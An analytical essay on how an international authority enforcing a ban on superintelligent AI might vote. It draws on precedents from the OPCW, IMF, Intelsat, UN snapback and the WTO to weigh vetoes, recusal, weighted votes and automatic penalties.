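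Taiwan would have no seat, despite its central place in chipmaking. The drafters suggest an arrangement like the one for its nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan would accept inspections and declare itself bound by the treaty's principles. Like Brazil under the two-state draft, it would have duties but no vote, though its cooperation matters much more.

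### How rotation works at the chemical weapons body

The September draft takes its three-part structure (a conference of all parties, a smaller council and a technical secretariat) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members and no permanent seats. The conference elects members by region for two-year terms: ten from Western Europe and other states such as the United States, nine each from Africa and Asia, seven from Latin America and the Caribbean, and five from Eastern Europe. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Decisions of substance normally need the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28, so 14 members can block one.

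The convention gives every party the right to serve in turn but does not bar immediate re-election. Some powerful states have served term after term, much as the designated members do at the IAEA. They still need the other parties to keep electing them, though a regional group usually agrees on its candidates beforehand, which leaves the conference no real choice.

Russia lost its seat in November 2023, when that arrangement broke down. It competed with Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania for three Eastern European places, and the conference elected the other three. Russia had invaded Ukraine the year before, and many governments blamed it for the nerve agent poisonings of Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia could not have been voted off the UN Security Council over those events, because its seat there is permanent.

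Russia stayed in the convention and kept its vote in the conference, which is some evidence that a great power will tolerate losing a council seat. But the seat was worth fairly little, since it carried one vote in 41 and no veto. Voting China off an AI council would be riskier. The authority would lose regular contact with one of the two governments it most needs to watch, and China would have less reason to accept decisions it had no part in making. The September draft avoids that risk by giving the permanent five fixed seats, so it rotates only the members least likely to build superintelligence.

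Rotation can also seat governments that know little about AI. The OPCW partly addresses this by expecting each region to reserve some of its places, sixteen of the 41 overall, for countries with large chemical industries. The September draft has no similar rule. Its commentary cites the IAEA's seats for the technically "most advanced" member of each region as a precedent for the ten elected seats, but the draft adopts only the geographic spread. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all important to the chip supply chain, could therefore be off the council at the same time.

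How much this matters depends on the vote. A diplomat does not need to understand chip design to judge whether a government has explained a building that uses as much power as a small town. Setting a training threshold is harder, and the draft has the technical secretariat propose changes for the council to accept or reject. The council's elected members would probably follow the secretariat most of the time. That makes the choice of Director-General more important and is a reasonable argument for requiring a two-thirds vote for the appointment.

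A more serious gap is in access to intelligence. The evidence for a challenge inspection may come from satellites or informants that the accusing government will not reveal to fourteen other members. Elected members would then have to trust a summary from a rival of the accused. If they reject too many requests, real violations will go uninspected, and an inspection is the easiest way to check the summary.

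### Buying and bullying elected members

The record of the UN Security Council suggests that governments try to buy elected members' votes. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it took an elected seat. The effect was larger in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote was worth more, and it closely tracked when the country joined and left the Council. Governments have also used threats. The United States cut aid to Yemen soon after Yemen voted in 1990 against authorising force to remove Iraq from Kuwait.

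Pressure does not always succeed. In early 2003 the United States and Britain pressed elected members to support a second resolution on Iraq. These included Chile and Mexico, which traded heavily with the United States and had a lot to lose. The United States and Britain withdrew the resolution without having found nine votes, though France had also threatened a veto.

If an AI ban authority gave great powers a veto, a guilty one could stop an inspection alone and risk only embarrassment. In the fifteen-seat council, it would have to win over seven other governments to stop an inspection at a full meeting, and keep them all quiet about how it had done so. Some might be allies who would help without a bribe. Still, seven is a large number of governments to corrupt for each suspicious building, and they would demand more if they suspected they were helping to hide superintelligence.

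The counting rule affects how hard it is to block an inspection. Suppose China votes no, seven members vote yes and seven abstain under Chinese pressure. If the inspection needs a majority of all members, it fails by one vote, and none of the abstaining governments has to defend China openly. If only votes cast count, it passes by seven to one. To block it, China would have to persuade some of the abstaining governments to vote no in public, which is a bigger favour to ask.

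Counting only votes cast therefore makes quiet corruption harder, but it also lets a handful of members make decisions, as described earlier. A treaty could deal with both problems by counting votes cast, requiring at least seven in favour and dropping the quorum. Six governments could then no longer order an inspection by themselves or prevent one by not attending.

### Taking the accused out of the vote

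A recusal rule, which bars a state from voting on a case in which it is accused, applies the 1925 principle directly. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, used recusal in some procedures. Under Article 15, the Council's report on a dispute needed the agreement of all members except the parties. Under Article 16, the Council could expel a state that had broken the Covenant if all the other League members represented on the Council agreed. It expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland.

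The gaps in the rule affected how the League handled the Manchurian crisis. After Japanese troops began occupying Manchuria in September 1931, the Council first dealt with the case under Article 11, a general provision on threats of war that did not exclude the parties' votes. In October thirteen members voted for a resolution setting a date for Japan to withdraw, but it failed because Japan voted against it. China later had the case moved to the League's Assembly under Article 15, which did not let Japan's vote block a report. The Assembly adopted a report in February 1933 by 42 votes to one. Japan announced the next month that it would leave the League, and it kept Manchuria.

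Recusal thus let the League reach a verdict about sixteen months late, but it did not help enforce that verdict. An AI ban authority could avoid most of that delay by applying recusal at every stage of a case, so that the accused could not benefit from which article the case was brought under.

The UN Charter's rule that parties to a dispute must abstain, in Article 27(3), is narrower and does not cover votes on sanctions or force. Governments can also argue over whether a case is a "dispute" or merely a "situation", which has no parties. Some members followed the rule in the early years. For example, Argentina did not vote in 1960 on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. The Council has seldom applied the rule since.

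Even when the parties to a dispute abstain, their allies can still vote. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 sailors died. Britain brought the case to the Security Council, which voted in March 1947 on a resolution stating that the mines could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge. As a party to the dispute, Britain did not vote. Seven members voted in favour, enough to pass it under the rules of the time, but the Soviet Union, then Albania's ally and not itself a party to the dispute, vetoed the resolution.

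A treaty that postpones the choice of a voting rule may end up with the Security Council's veto. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations. Meanwhile, parties would report suspected dangerous development to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto sanctions, including sanctions against itself.

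In a council without vetoes, recusal barely changes the number of votes needed. If China steps aside from a vote in the fifteen-seat council, fourteen members remain, but a majority is still eight and two-thirds is still ten. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and excludes both the accuser and the accused when the OPCW's council votes on stopping a challenge inspection. Doing the same here would leave thirteen members, with seven needed for a majority. But the treaty would need a rule that recused members don't count toward the total. If an inspection still needed eight votes, excluding the accuser would remove a vote in favor without lowering the threshold.

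*Article III* has no recusal rule, even though the draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The omission would rarely change a result, but it lets an accused member help write the decision, chair the meeting and offer favours during the debate. A simple recusal rule would stop the member from writing the decision or chairing the meeting, and would make offering favours more awkward.

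A recusal rule would also need protection against abuse. If an accusation were enough to disqualify a state, the United States could name China, Russia and two of their allies in one complaint and remove four likely opponents from the vote. Excluding the accuser as well would discourage this only slightly, since the United States would lose one vote and its opponents four. A better rule would treat each accused state as a separate case, so Russia could not vote on Russian sites but could still vote on Chinese ones.

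### When the majority does not bear the cost

Recusal and rotation do not address the unequal burden. Under the September draft, parties would fund the agency on a scale based on the UN's, with a minimum and a maximum that the council sets. The United States and China together pay about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget under the scale for 2025 to 2027. They would have two of the fifteen votes on the council and two of perhaps 190 in the conference that adopts the agency's budget.

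For states with frontier developers, the main sacrifices would be the AI systems they could not build and the secrets inspectors might see. A majority made up mostly of states without such developers could tighten the thresholds or order repeated inspections while giving up little itself. It might do so for good reasons, since its citizens would also die if superintelligence went wrong. But it might also use inspections to learn about American or Chinese technology, or to win trade concessions.

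Countries are currently divided along roughly these lines. According to The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, twenty countries and the European Union, including Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, have called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI. There are enough signatories to fill the ten elected seats twice, but they could not compel the United States or China to open a data centre to inspectors.

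The same column gives a reason to want majority voting anyway. UN experts began negotiating rules for state conduct in cyberspace in 2004 and worked by consensus. They took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms, and the next round of talks ended in deadlock. AI thresholds would need revision much faster. Yet the column also concludes from those talks that norms are achievable only if the main adversaries take part. Both adversaries may leave a council that regularly outvotes them.

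## The case for weighted voting

A council could give the United States and China more votes than its other members because they would bear most of the ban's cost and do most of the work of enforcing it. Neither would have enough votes to block a decision alone, so a state accused of building superintelligence would need other governments to take its side.

Neither detailed ban draft uses weighted voting. *Article III* gives each of its fifteen members one vote, and Scher and colleagues require their two members to agree. Practical experience with weighted voting comes mainly from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and from Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites.

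### When a large vote becomes a veto

Let *T* be the total weight of all members, *q* the quota and *w* the weight of one member. If that member votes no, the others can cast at most *T* − *w* votes, and the decision fails if this is less than *q*. A member therefore has a veto exactly when *w* is greater than *T* − *q*.

Suppose the United States and China hold four votes each and three smaller members hold one each, so *T* is 11. At a quota of six, *T* − *q* is five, so neither great power has a veto. The United States and two smaller members can then order an inspection in China over China's objection.

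At a quota of seven, *T* − *q* is four. A weight of four is not greater than four, so there is still no veto. But the United States now needs all three smaller members, and China can stop the inspection by winning over one of them.

At a quota of eight, each great power has a veto, and the council works in practice like the two-state council. The three smaller members hold 27 per cent of the votes but lose all influence, because the two great powers can pass anything they agree on and nothing passes if they disagree.

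*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the same choice for AI chips that would enforce agreed rules on their own use, with states voting on changes to the rules. If *k* of *n* votes can change the rules, the paper gives *n* − *k* as the number of votes a state needs to block a change. This is one too few, because the other states would still have the *k* votes they need, as in the example with a quota of seven.

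The main risk described in the paper is that a majority could collude to write rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country, out of hostility or to force that country to share its technology. But the power to overrule a single state could also prevent that state from becoming too dominant. Governments might accept this power if they did not know which of them would be overruled, but the United States and China have a fairly good idea which states those would be.

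### Measuring influence

The Banzhaf index shows more about a member's voting power than the veto test does. The American lawyer John Banzhaf used it in 1965 to show that three of the six members of a New York county board had votes that could never change a result. To calculate it, one lists every way the other members could vote and counts the cases in which a given member's vote decides the outcome. That member's index is its count divided by the total for all members.

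In the five-member council, the other four members can vote in sixteen ways. At a quota of six, a great power is decisive when the others cast between two and five yes votes. This happens in eight cases, four without the other great power's support (any two smaller members, or all three) and four with it (the other great power alone, or with one smaller member). A smaller member is decisive only when the others cast exactly five yes votes, which happens in the four cases where one great power and one other smaller member vote yes. The ratio of decisive cases is therefore 8:8:4:4:4.

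At a quota of seven, a great power is decisive when the others cast three to six votes. This happens in one case where the other great power votes no and seven where it votes yes, so the count is again eight. A smaller member is decisive only when the others cast exactly six votes, which can happen in two ways, so the ratio is 8:8:2:2:2. At a quota of eight, a great power is decisive whenever the other votes yes, which is again eight cases. A smaller member would need the others to cast exactly seven votes, which is impossible, so the ratio is 8:8:0:0:0.

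| Quota | Decisive cases | Index of each great power | Index of each smaller member | Combinations that pass, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8:8:4:4:4 | 28.6% | 14.3% | 16 |
| 7 | 8:8:2:2:2 | 36.4% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 8 | 8:8:0:0:0 | 50% | 0% | 8 |
| 9 | 7:7:1:1:1 | 41.2% | 5.9% | 7 |
| 10 | 4:4:2:2:2 | 28.6% | 14.3% | 4 |
| 11 | 1:1:1:1:1 | 20% | 20% | 1 |

At a quota of seven, a great power's share of influence happens to equal its share of the votes, four-elevenths or 36.4 per cent. Raising the quota from six to eight gives a great power no additional decisive cases. Its share of influence rises because the smaller members lose their decisive cases. Fewer proposals also pass. Above eight, a great power's share falls again because the two great powers can no longer pass a decision without at least one smaller member.

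According to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), the economist Dennis Leech found that the United States' index at the IMF similarly falls steeply as the quota rises, and that the 85 per cent quota severely limits the Fund's ability to act. The index can therefore mislead anyone whose main concern is shielding. In the example, a great power scores 28.6 per cent at quotas of both six and ten, but has a veto only at ten.

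The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If the three smaller members were Britain, Japan and Australia, the United States would usually win at a quota of six or seven and China would usually lose. China would then have good reason to insist on a quota of eight, even though the two countries have equal votes.

### Recusal and the size of the quota

If the United States accuses China of a breach and China must recuse itself, seven votes remain, four of them American. Recusal makes no difference under an unchanged quota of six or seven, because China would have voted no anyway. If the quota remains eight, even a unanimous vote cannot find China in breach, so China keeps its veto despite the recusal.

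A treaty could instead keep the quota at the same fraction of the remaining votes, rounded up. A quota of six votes out of eleven then becomes four out of seven, and the United States can find China in breach without any other member's vote.

| Original quota | China recused, quota unchanged | China recused, quota recalculated | Both recused, quota recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | United States and two others | United States alone | Two of the three others |
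| 7 | United States and all three others | United States and one other | Two of the three others |
| 8 | Impossible | United States and two others | All three others |

If only China is recused, the United States also has a veto at all three quotas, so Brazil could not obtain a finding against China that the United States opposed. If both are recused, neither judges its rival, but three minor members would decide the most dangerous cases. Recusal can decide a case here because the weights are so uneven; with equal votes, it would barely change the numbers.

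When the IMF suspends a member's voting rights, nobody casts that member's votes, and the Fund leaves them out of the total for nearly all purposes. This rule comes from the IMF's *Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, which have since taken effect, and it matters even for the Fund's most powerful member.

### The IMF's 85 per cent quota

The United States can veto major IMF decisions because of its share of the votes, although no clause in the IMF's founding text gives it a veto by name. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) puts that share at 16.49 per cent. Major decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so any member with more than 15 per cent can block them. The United States exceeds that threshold by about one and a half percentage points. Most daily decisions, such as approving a loan, need half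 the votes, and no member can block them alone.

Votes in the IMF mostly follow each member's financial subscription, called its "quota". Members also receive equal numbers of "basic votes", but these make up only 5.502 per cent of the total, or about 0.03 per cent for each of the 191 members.

A great power can keep a veto while its voting weight declines if the majority required for a decision rises. The original Articles, printed in the US Statutes at Large, required only four-fifths of the votes to change subscriptions. Under that rule, a member would need more than 20 per cent of the votes to block a change, and the United States now has less than that. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how the United States let its share fall to make room for new members while protecting its veto.

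The same report shows how slowly voting weights can change. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, but it still holds only about 6 per cent of IMF votes. If its votes matched its economy, China would pass 15 per cent and gain a veto too. The United States can block any such change, because changes to subscriptions also need 85 per cent of the votes. China's frustration helped motivate it to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds 26.4 per cent of the votes and has a veto over the most important decisions, which need 75 per cent.

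Even a reform that leaves voting shares alone can stall. In December 2023 the IMF's members approved larger subscriptions without changing voting shares, but the US Congress had to authorise the US increase. It had not done so by April 2026, when Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported that some Republicans thought the deal favoured China because it promised to revisit the shares later. Countries' shares of AI chips can shift much faster than their shares of the world economy, so if an AI ban authority copied the IMF's rules, its voting weights could soon be badly outdated.

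The United States cannot veto the suspension of its own IMF voting rights by itself. According to the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016), suspension needs only 70 per cent of the vote, so the United States would need allies with about another 13.5 per cent to block it. If it were suspended, its votes would leave the total and it could no longer veto its own expulsion, which needs 85 per cent. The Fund has suspended the voting rights of Sudan, Zaire and Zimbabwe, but never those of a great power. Still, an AI treaty could adopt the same approach, requiring a smaller majority to suspend a violator's vote than to change the rules.

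Weighted votes may also help keep a great power inside an institution. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reports that the second Trump administration left 66 international bodies but stayed in the IMF, which the article presents as useful to Washington partly because of US voting power there. That power includes a veto, however, so it is unclear from this case whether the United States would accept a large vote without a veto.

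### Intelsat and the joint-project proposals

Intelsat offers some evidence on that question, because the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes there over time. Under the interim agreement of 1964, votes followed expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent. New members could take no more than 17 per cent in total, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

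The other members still had some influence, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed within 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but could not block them if the other three countries backed the United States.

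A voting quota that falls over time could suit an AI ban authority. Allies of a suspected state could demand a short delay to examine the evidence, after which a smaller majority could order the inspection. A delay of 60 days would be far too long for inspecting a hidden data centre, but 24 hours might be tolerable.

The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent. That was still enough to block a decision under the governing board's main rule, which required two-thirds of the votes. But the agreement also allowed a decision to pass with the support of all but three governors, whatever their voting weights, so the United States could block one only with enough allies on the board.

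The United States expected its technical lead to shrink, and it accepted less influence later in return for speed and control over the early choices. It might make a similar bargain over a ban, since the first few years would settle the definitions and inspection methods. But the United States founded Intelsat with friendly countries, and the Soviet Union stayed outside and launched a rival system in 1971. A ban authority would have to include the United States' rival from the start, because a competing program to build superintelligence would defeat the authority's purpose.

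Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive work. It does not propose a ban, and it leaves open how to set the voting weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further and favours a project with a monopoly on AGI development. Its plan would reportedly give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone and to hold a veto under any majority rule.

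Unequal votes are easier to justify in a joint project to build AI than in a ban. Members of a joint project invest different amounts and receive returns, much as shareholders do, and a country might accept a small vote in exchange for access to a valuable system. A ban provides safety to every member regardless of what it contributes, and the countries that would have invested the most in AI give up the most. A joint project with a monopoly on AGI would resemble a ban for countries outside it, but its members would be building what an AI ban authority is meant to prevent.

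### Requiring two majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, usually one of members and one of weighted votes. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, an amendment to the Articles needs the support of three-fifths of the members and 85 per cent of the votes. The count of members stops a few rich states from rewriting the rules by themselves, but the United States keeps its veto because a proposal must still pass the weighted count.

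The same is true of the five-member example. If a decision requires eight votes and the support of three of the five members, the United States and China need one smaller member to join them. The smaller members regain some influence, and the ratio becomes 7:7:1:1:1, the same as if the quota had risen to nine. Each great power keeps its veto. Requiring a second majority makes decisions harder to pass, so it can protect small states from the great powers, but it cannot help the council act against a great power.

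The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has used double majorities to tighten its limits. Its parties first seek consensus. Under the original text, if they could not reach it, a change needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of the consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the largest users the most weight. The weighting would have made less sense as the treaty succeeded, because the states slowest to give up the chemicals would have held a growing share of the weight.

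In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, in addition to the two-thirds majority. Neither group could then impose a change on the other, and no single country had a veto. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of countries with advanced AI industries and a majority of the rest. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, giving each a veto. Adding Britain, France, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea would make a majority four of seven and remove those vetoes, but it would leave China outnumbered by American allies in its own group.

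The European Union limits blocking more directly. Many decisions in its Council need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, but it takes at least four states to block a decision on the population requirement. An AI treaty could likewise require at least two members to vote no before a proposal fails. In the example with a quota of eight, China would then need the support of one smaller member to stop an inspection. The great powers would keep their large votes, and the drafters would not have to rely on each member's weight staying too small to block a proposal alone.

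### What the votes should measure

**Computing capacity.** Weighting votes by AI chips would give the most votes to the countries that could most easily break the ban, which are also the ones the authority most needs as members. It would also reward them for building more. Suppose each unit of capacity carries one vote and decisions need 60 per cent of the total. If China and another great power have four units each and three other members have one each, a decision needs 6.6 of the 11 votes. Neither great power has a veto, because the other four members together hold seven. If China adds one unit, the total rises to 12 and a decision needs 7.2 votes. The other members still hold seven, so China has gained a veto over inspections of its data centres by expanding them by a quarter.

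The United States could remove China's veto by also adding a unit of computing capacity. The total would then be 13 votes and a decision would need 7.8, so the other members could pass it without China by using their eight votes. Neither country would have a veto, as at the start, but both would have 25 per cent more computing capacity.

Counting only chips under inspection would encourage governments to declare what they have. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in use under supervision, so inspectors would already have the figures. Governments could still gain voting weight by adding chips. Fixing the weights at a past date would remove that incentive, but the weights would become outdated, and if negotiators announced the date in advance, governments would race to build before it.

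Weighting votes by chip production would give more say to countries that can cut off a violator's supplies, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. But an advanced chip may combine an American design, Taiwanese manufacturing and Dutch equipment, and there is no obvious formula for dividing the credit. Giving Taiwan votes would also cause problems with China, although there is a precedent in the Asian Development Bank. Taiwan has belonged to the bank since 1966 and stayed when China joined in 1986, but under the name "Taipei, China", to which it still objects. Weighting by production would also reward countries for building new chip factories, and more factories would make the ban harder to police.

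Weighting votes by population has the strongest claim to fairness, because superintelligence would threaten everyone. It also wouldn't give countries more votes for building data centres. In a worldwide authority, India and China would each have 17 to 18 per cent of the votes, and the United States about 4 per cent. An American government would be unlikely to think that share reflected its power, so population would probably work only as the second count in a double majority.

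An authority could weight votes by each country's payments to its budget, which are easy to measure and do not depend on how many chips the country owns. On the current UN scale, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20. If votes followed that scale and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, neither country could block a decision alone, but the two together could. A government that stopped paying could also lose votes, which would make withholding money less attractive.

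If votes followed payments, a rich state could buy a veto. With a two-thirds quota, capping each member's share at 30 per cent would prevent any member from blocking a decision alone. *Article III* lets the executive council set its ceiling on contributions. Under weighted voting by payment, the treaty itself would have to fix the ceiling, because otherwise the states with the most votes could help to raise their own limit.

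## The case for penalties that start without a vote

Vetoes, equal votes and weighted votes all determine how many governments must agree before an authority acts. A treaty can also specify what happens when they fail to agree. If a penalty starts on a fixed date unless the council votes to stop it, a state can't prevent the penalty by blocking the vote.

When a penalty starts automatically and only a vote can stop it, the voting rule favours enforcement because a blocking minority can keep the penalty in place. If stopping it takes a fixed number of votes, members of that minority need only abstain or stay away. Friends of the violator would have to defend it in public, not just keep quiet.

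Chemical weapons inspections, UN sanctions on Iran and rulings at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have all used this kind of reversed default. All three had problems, but never because the accused state won the vote.

### Inspections that go ahead unless the council stops them

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. It sends the request to the OPCW's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, helps correct it if necessary and starts preparing the inspection. The accused state gets at least twelve hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The council follows the case, but "its deliberations shall not delay the inspection process".

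The council can cancel the inspection within twelve hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. With 41 members, cancellation needs 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if eleven members do not vote to cancel it. The accuser and the accused may not vote. If both sit on the council, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them do not vote to cancel.

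Few votes on contested cases reach the 31 needed to cancel an inspection. In 2020 the council adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, after OPCW investigators held Syrian forces responsible for several attacks. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 29 members voted for it, three voted against and nine abstained.

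No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. Russia, Syria's ally, would have needed the votes of thirty other members of the convention's Executive Council to stop the inspection.

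Governments have reasons not to request inspections, and no voting rule removes those reasons. An accuser must explain its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If the accused government cleans the site in time, inspectors will find nothing and it can claim to be innocent. It can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's factories. In the convention's early years, some officials and analysts worried that the right to request inspections would stop deterring anyone if it went unused. The right may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can show that it did.

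The negotiators of the nuclear test-ban treaty, concluded in 1996, could have copied the chemical weapons rule but didn't. FAS's *Article IV*, a commentary that sets out the American reading of the treaty, describes a long "red-light, green-light" dispute. States on the red-light side wanted an inspection to proceed automatically unless the council voted against it. States on the green-light side wanted the council to vote in favour first, and some of them, including China, wanted a two-thirds majority. The negotiators settled on requiring 30 of the council's 51 votes in favour. According to the commentary, they could not have concluded the treaty without this compromise.

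The treaty (CTBTO, 2022) gives the council 96 hours to decide on a request. The accused state has 72 of those hours to explain the suspicious event. If fewer than 30 members vote yes, preparations stop and the request lapses. The default changes once an inspection has begun. The inspectors report within 25 days of the council's approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it. The negotiators evidently found an automatic rule easier to accept once the council had voted to let the inspectors in.

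Both AI ban drafts model their challenge inspections on the chemical convention, but both require the council's approval, as the test-ban treaty does.

| Council | If the council does nothing | Members needed to secure an inspection | Members needed to prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 41 members | Inspection goes ahead | 11 | 31 |
| Nuclear test ban, 51 members | No inspection | 30 | 22 |
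| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, 15 members | No inspection | 8 | 8 |
| Scher and colleagues, 2 members | No inspection | 2 | 1 |

(The figures assume that every member attends and that, in the chemical case, neither party to the dispute sits on the council.)

Reversing the default would change the two-member council most. Both governments would have to vote to stop an inspection of the suspected building in western China, so the United States could insist on one without China's agreement. China would have the same right over American sites. Scher and colleagues already cap challenge inspections at twenty a year in any one country, which would limit harassment. China could still obstruct the inspection by using its right of approval to reject every proposed inspector. To prevent this, the two governments would need to agree on a list of inspectors in advance and give up the right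 to reject them once a case had begun.

The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. So neither inspection rule has been applied to a real case, and the evidence for reversed defaults has to come from elsewhere.

### Sanctions that return by default

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal. The United States and its European allies wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new resolution. The drafters solved this by making the Council vote on whether to continue the relief.

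The procedure, known as snapback, begins when a participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then has thirty days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council doesn't adopt such a resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

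Continued sanctions relief for Iran therefore needed nine votes and no veto. Britain, France or the United States could each block it alone, while a Russian or Chinese veto would only have helped to bring the sanctions back. The veto was as strong as before, but it now served the governments that favoured penalties. Russia and China agreed to this in 2015, when the accused country would be Iran rather than one of them.

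The first attempt failed over who had the right to start the process. The United States left the deal in 2018 but gave notice in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected that claim, and the Council's president took no action. When the United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned, almost every other government ignored it.

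Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

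Neither resolution came near nine votes, so no government needed to use its veto. The default still decided the outcome, because even if all nine opponents of relief had voted for new sanctions under the ordinary rules, Russia and China could have vetoed them.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, and that their notice was therefore invalid. On 18 October, when Resolution 2231 would have expired if nobody had triggered snapback, Russia and China joined Iran in declaring the resolution terminated. They also opposed reviving the committee and expert panel that had monitored the old sanctions.

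The European Union and Britain reimposed their own sanctions within days. China buys most of Iran's exported oil and had no intention of enforcing the UN measures, which had never banned the oil trade. Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals and said a new arrangement with IAEA inspectors no longer applied. An automatic penalty can therefore reduce the access an authority needs to see whether the penalty is working.

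Snapback gave the Europeans a legal result that they could not have obtained by an ordinary vote, but it could not make two great powers carry it out. In an AI ban, the great powers could also be the accused, which would give them even more reason to dispute the notice.

### Rulings that every member must reject

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. The WTO reversed the rule. Its members adopt a panel's report within sixty days unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. They adopt an appeal ruling within thirty days unless they all agree to reject it. Rejection would need the agreement of the government that had just won, so adoption is practically automatic. The same rule covers permission to retaliate if the loser does not comply.

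The WTO's members have never rejected a report in this way. Powerful members lost regularly, and for about two decades they had no legal means of stopping a ruling.

The weakness was the appointment of judges, which still required ordinary consensus. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, and three had to hear each appeal. The United States complained that the body was exceeding its powers, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. By mid-December 2019 only one member remained, so the body could no longer hear cases.

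A government that loses a WTO case can again block the ruling by appealing it, because the appeals body has no judges and members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The European Union, China and other members have created a substitute appeals system, but it binds only the governments that join, and the United States has not joined.

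The same tactic could work in the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, because either founder can keep the post of Director-General empty. If a penalty could start only with the Director-General's signature, a founder that expected an accusation would have good reason to keep the post empty. A treaty could let the outgoing Director-General stay until a successor arrives, or pass the duty to a deputy. It would need a similar rule for every post the automatic process depends on.

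### What a trigger might look like in an AI ban

Suppose a treaty with the fifteen-seat council added a rule that suspends chip supplies to any state caught training above the 10^24 FLOP threshold.

| Time | Event | Who can stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Technical staff certify the breach and notify the council | The staff, by declining to certify |
| Hour 72 | Deadline for the accused state's explanation | The staff, by withdrawing the certificate |
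| Day 7 | Chip shipments to the accused state stop | Ten of the other fourteen members |
| After day 7 | The suspension continues | The staff, by certifying that the breach has ended, or the same ten votes |

If China were accused and could not vote, five of the other fourteen members could keep the suspension in place by not voting to lift it. The United States would need four other governments to join it in withholding their votes. Under the draft's existing rules, the United States would need seven others to vote with it to impose any penalty, assuming that every member attended.

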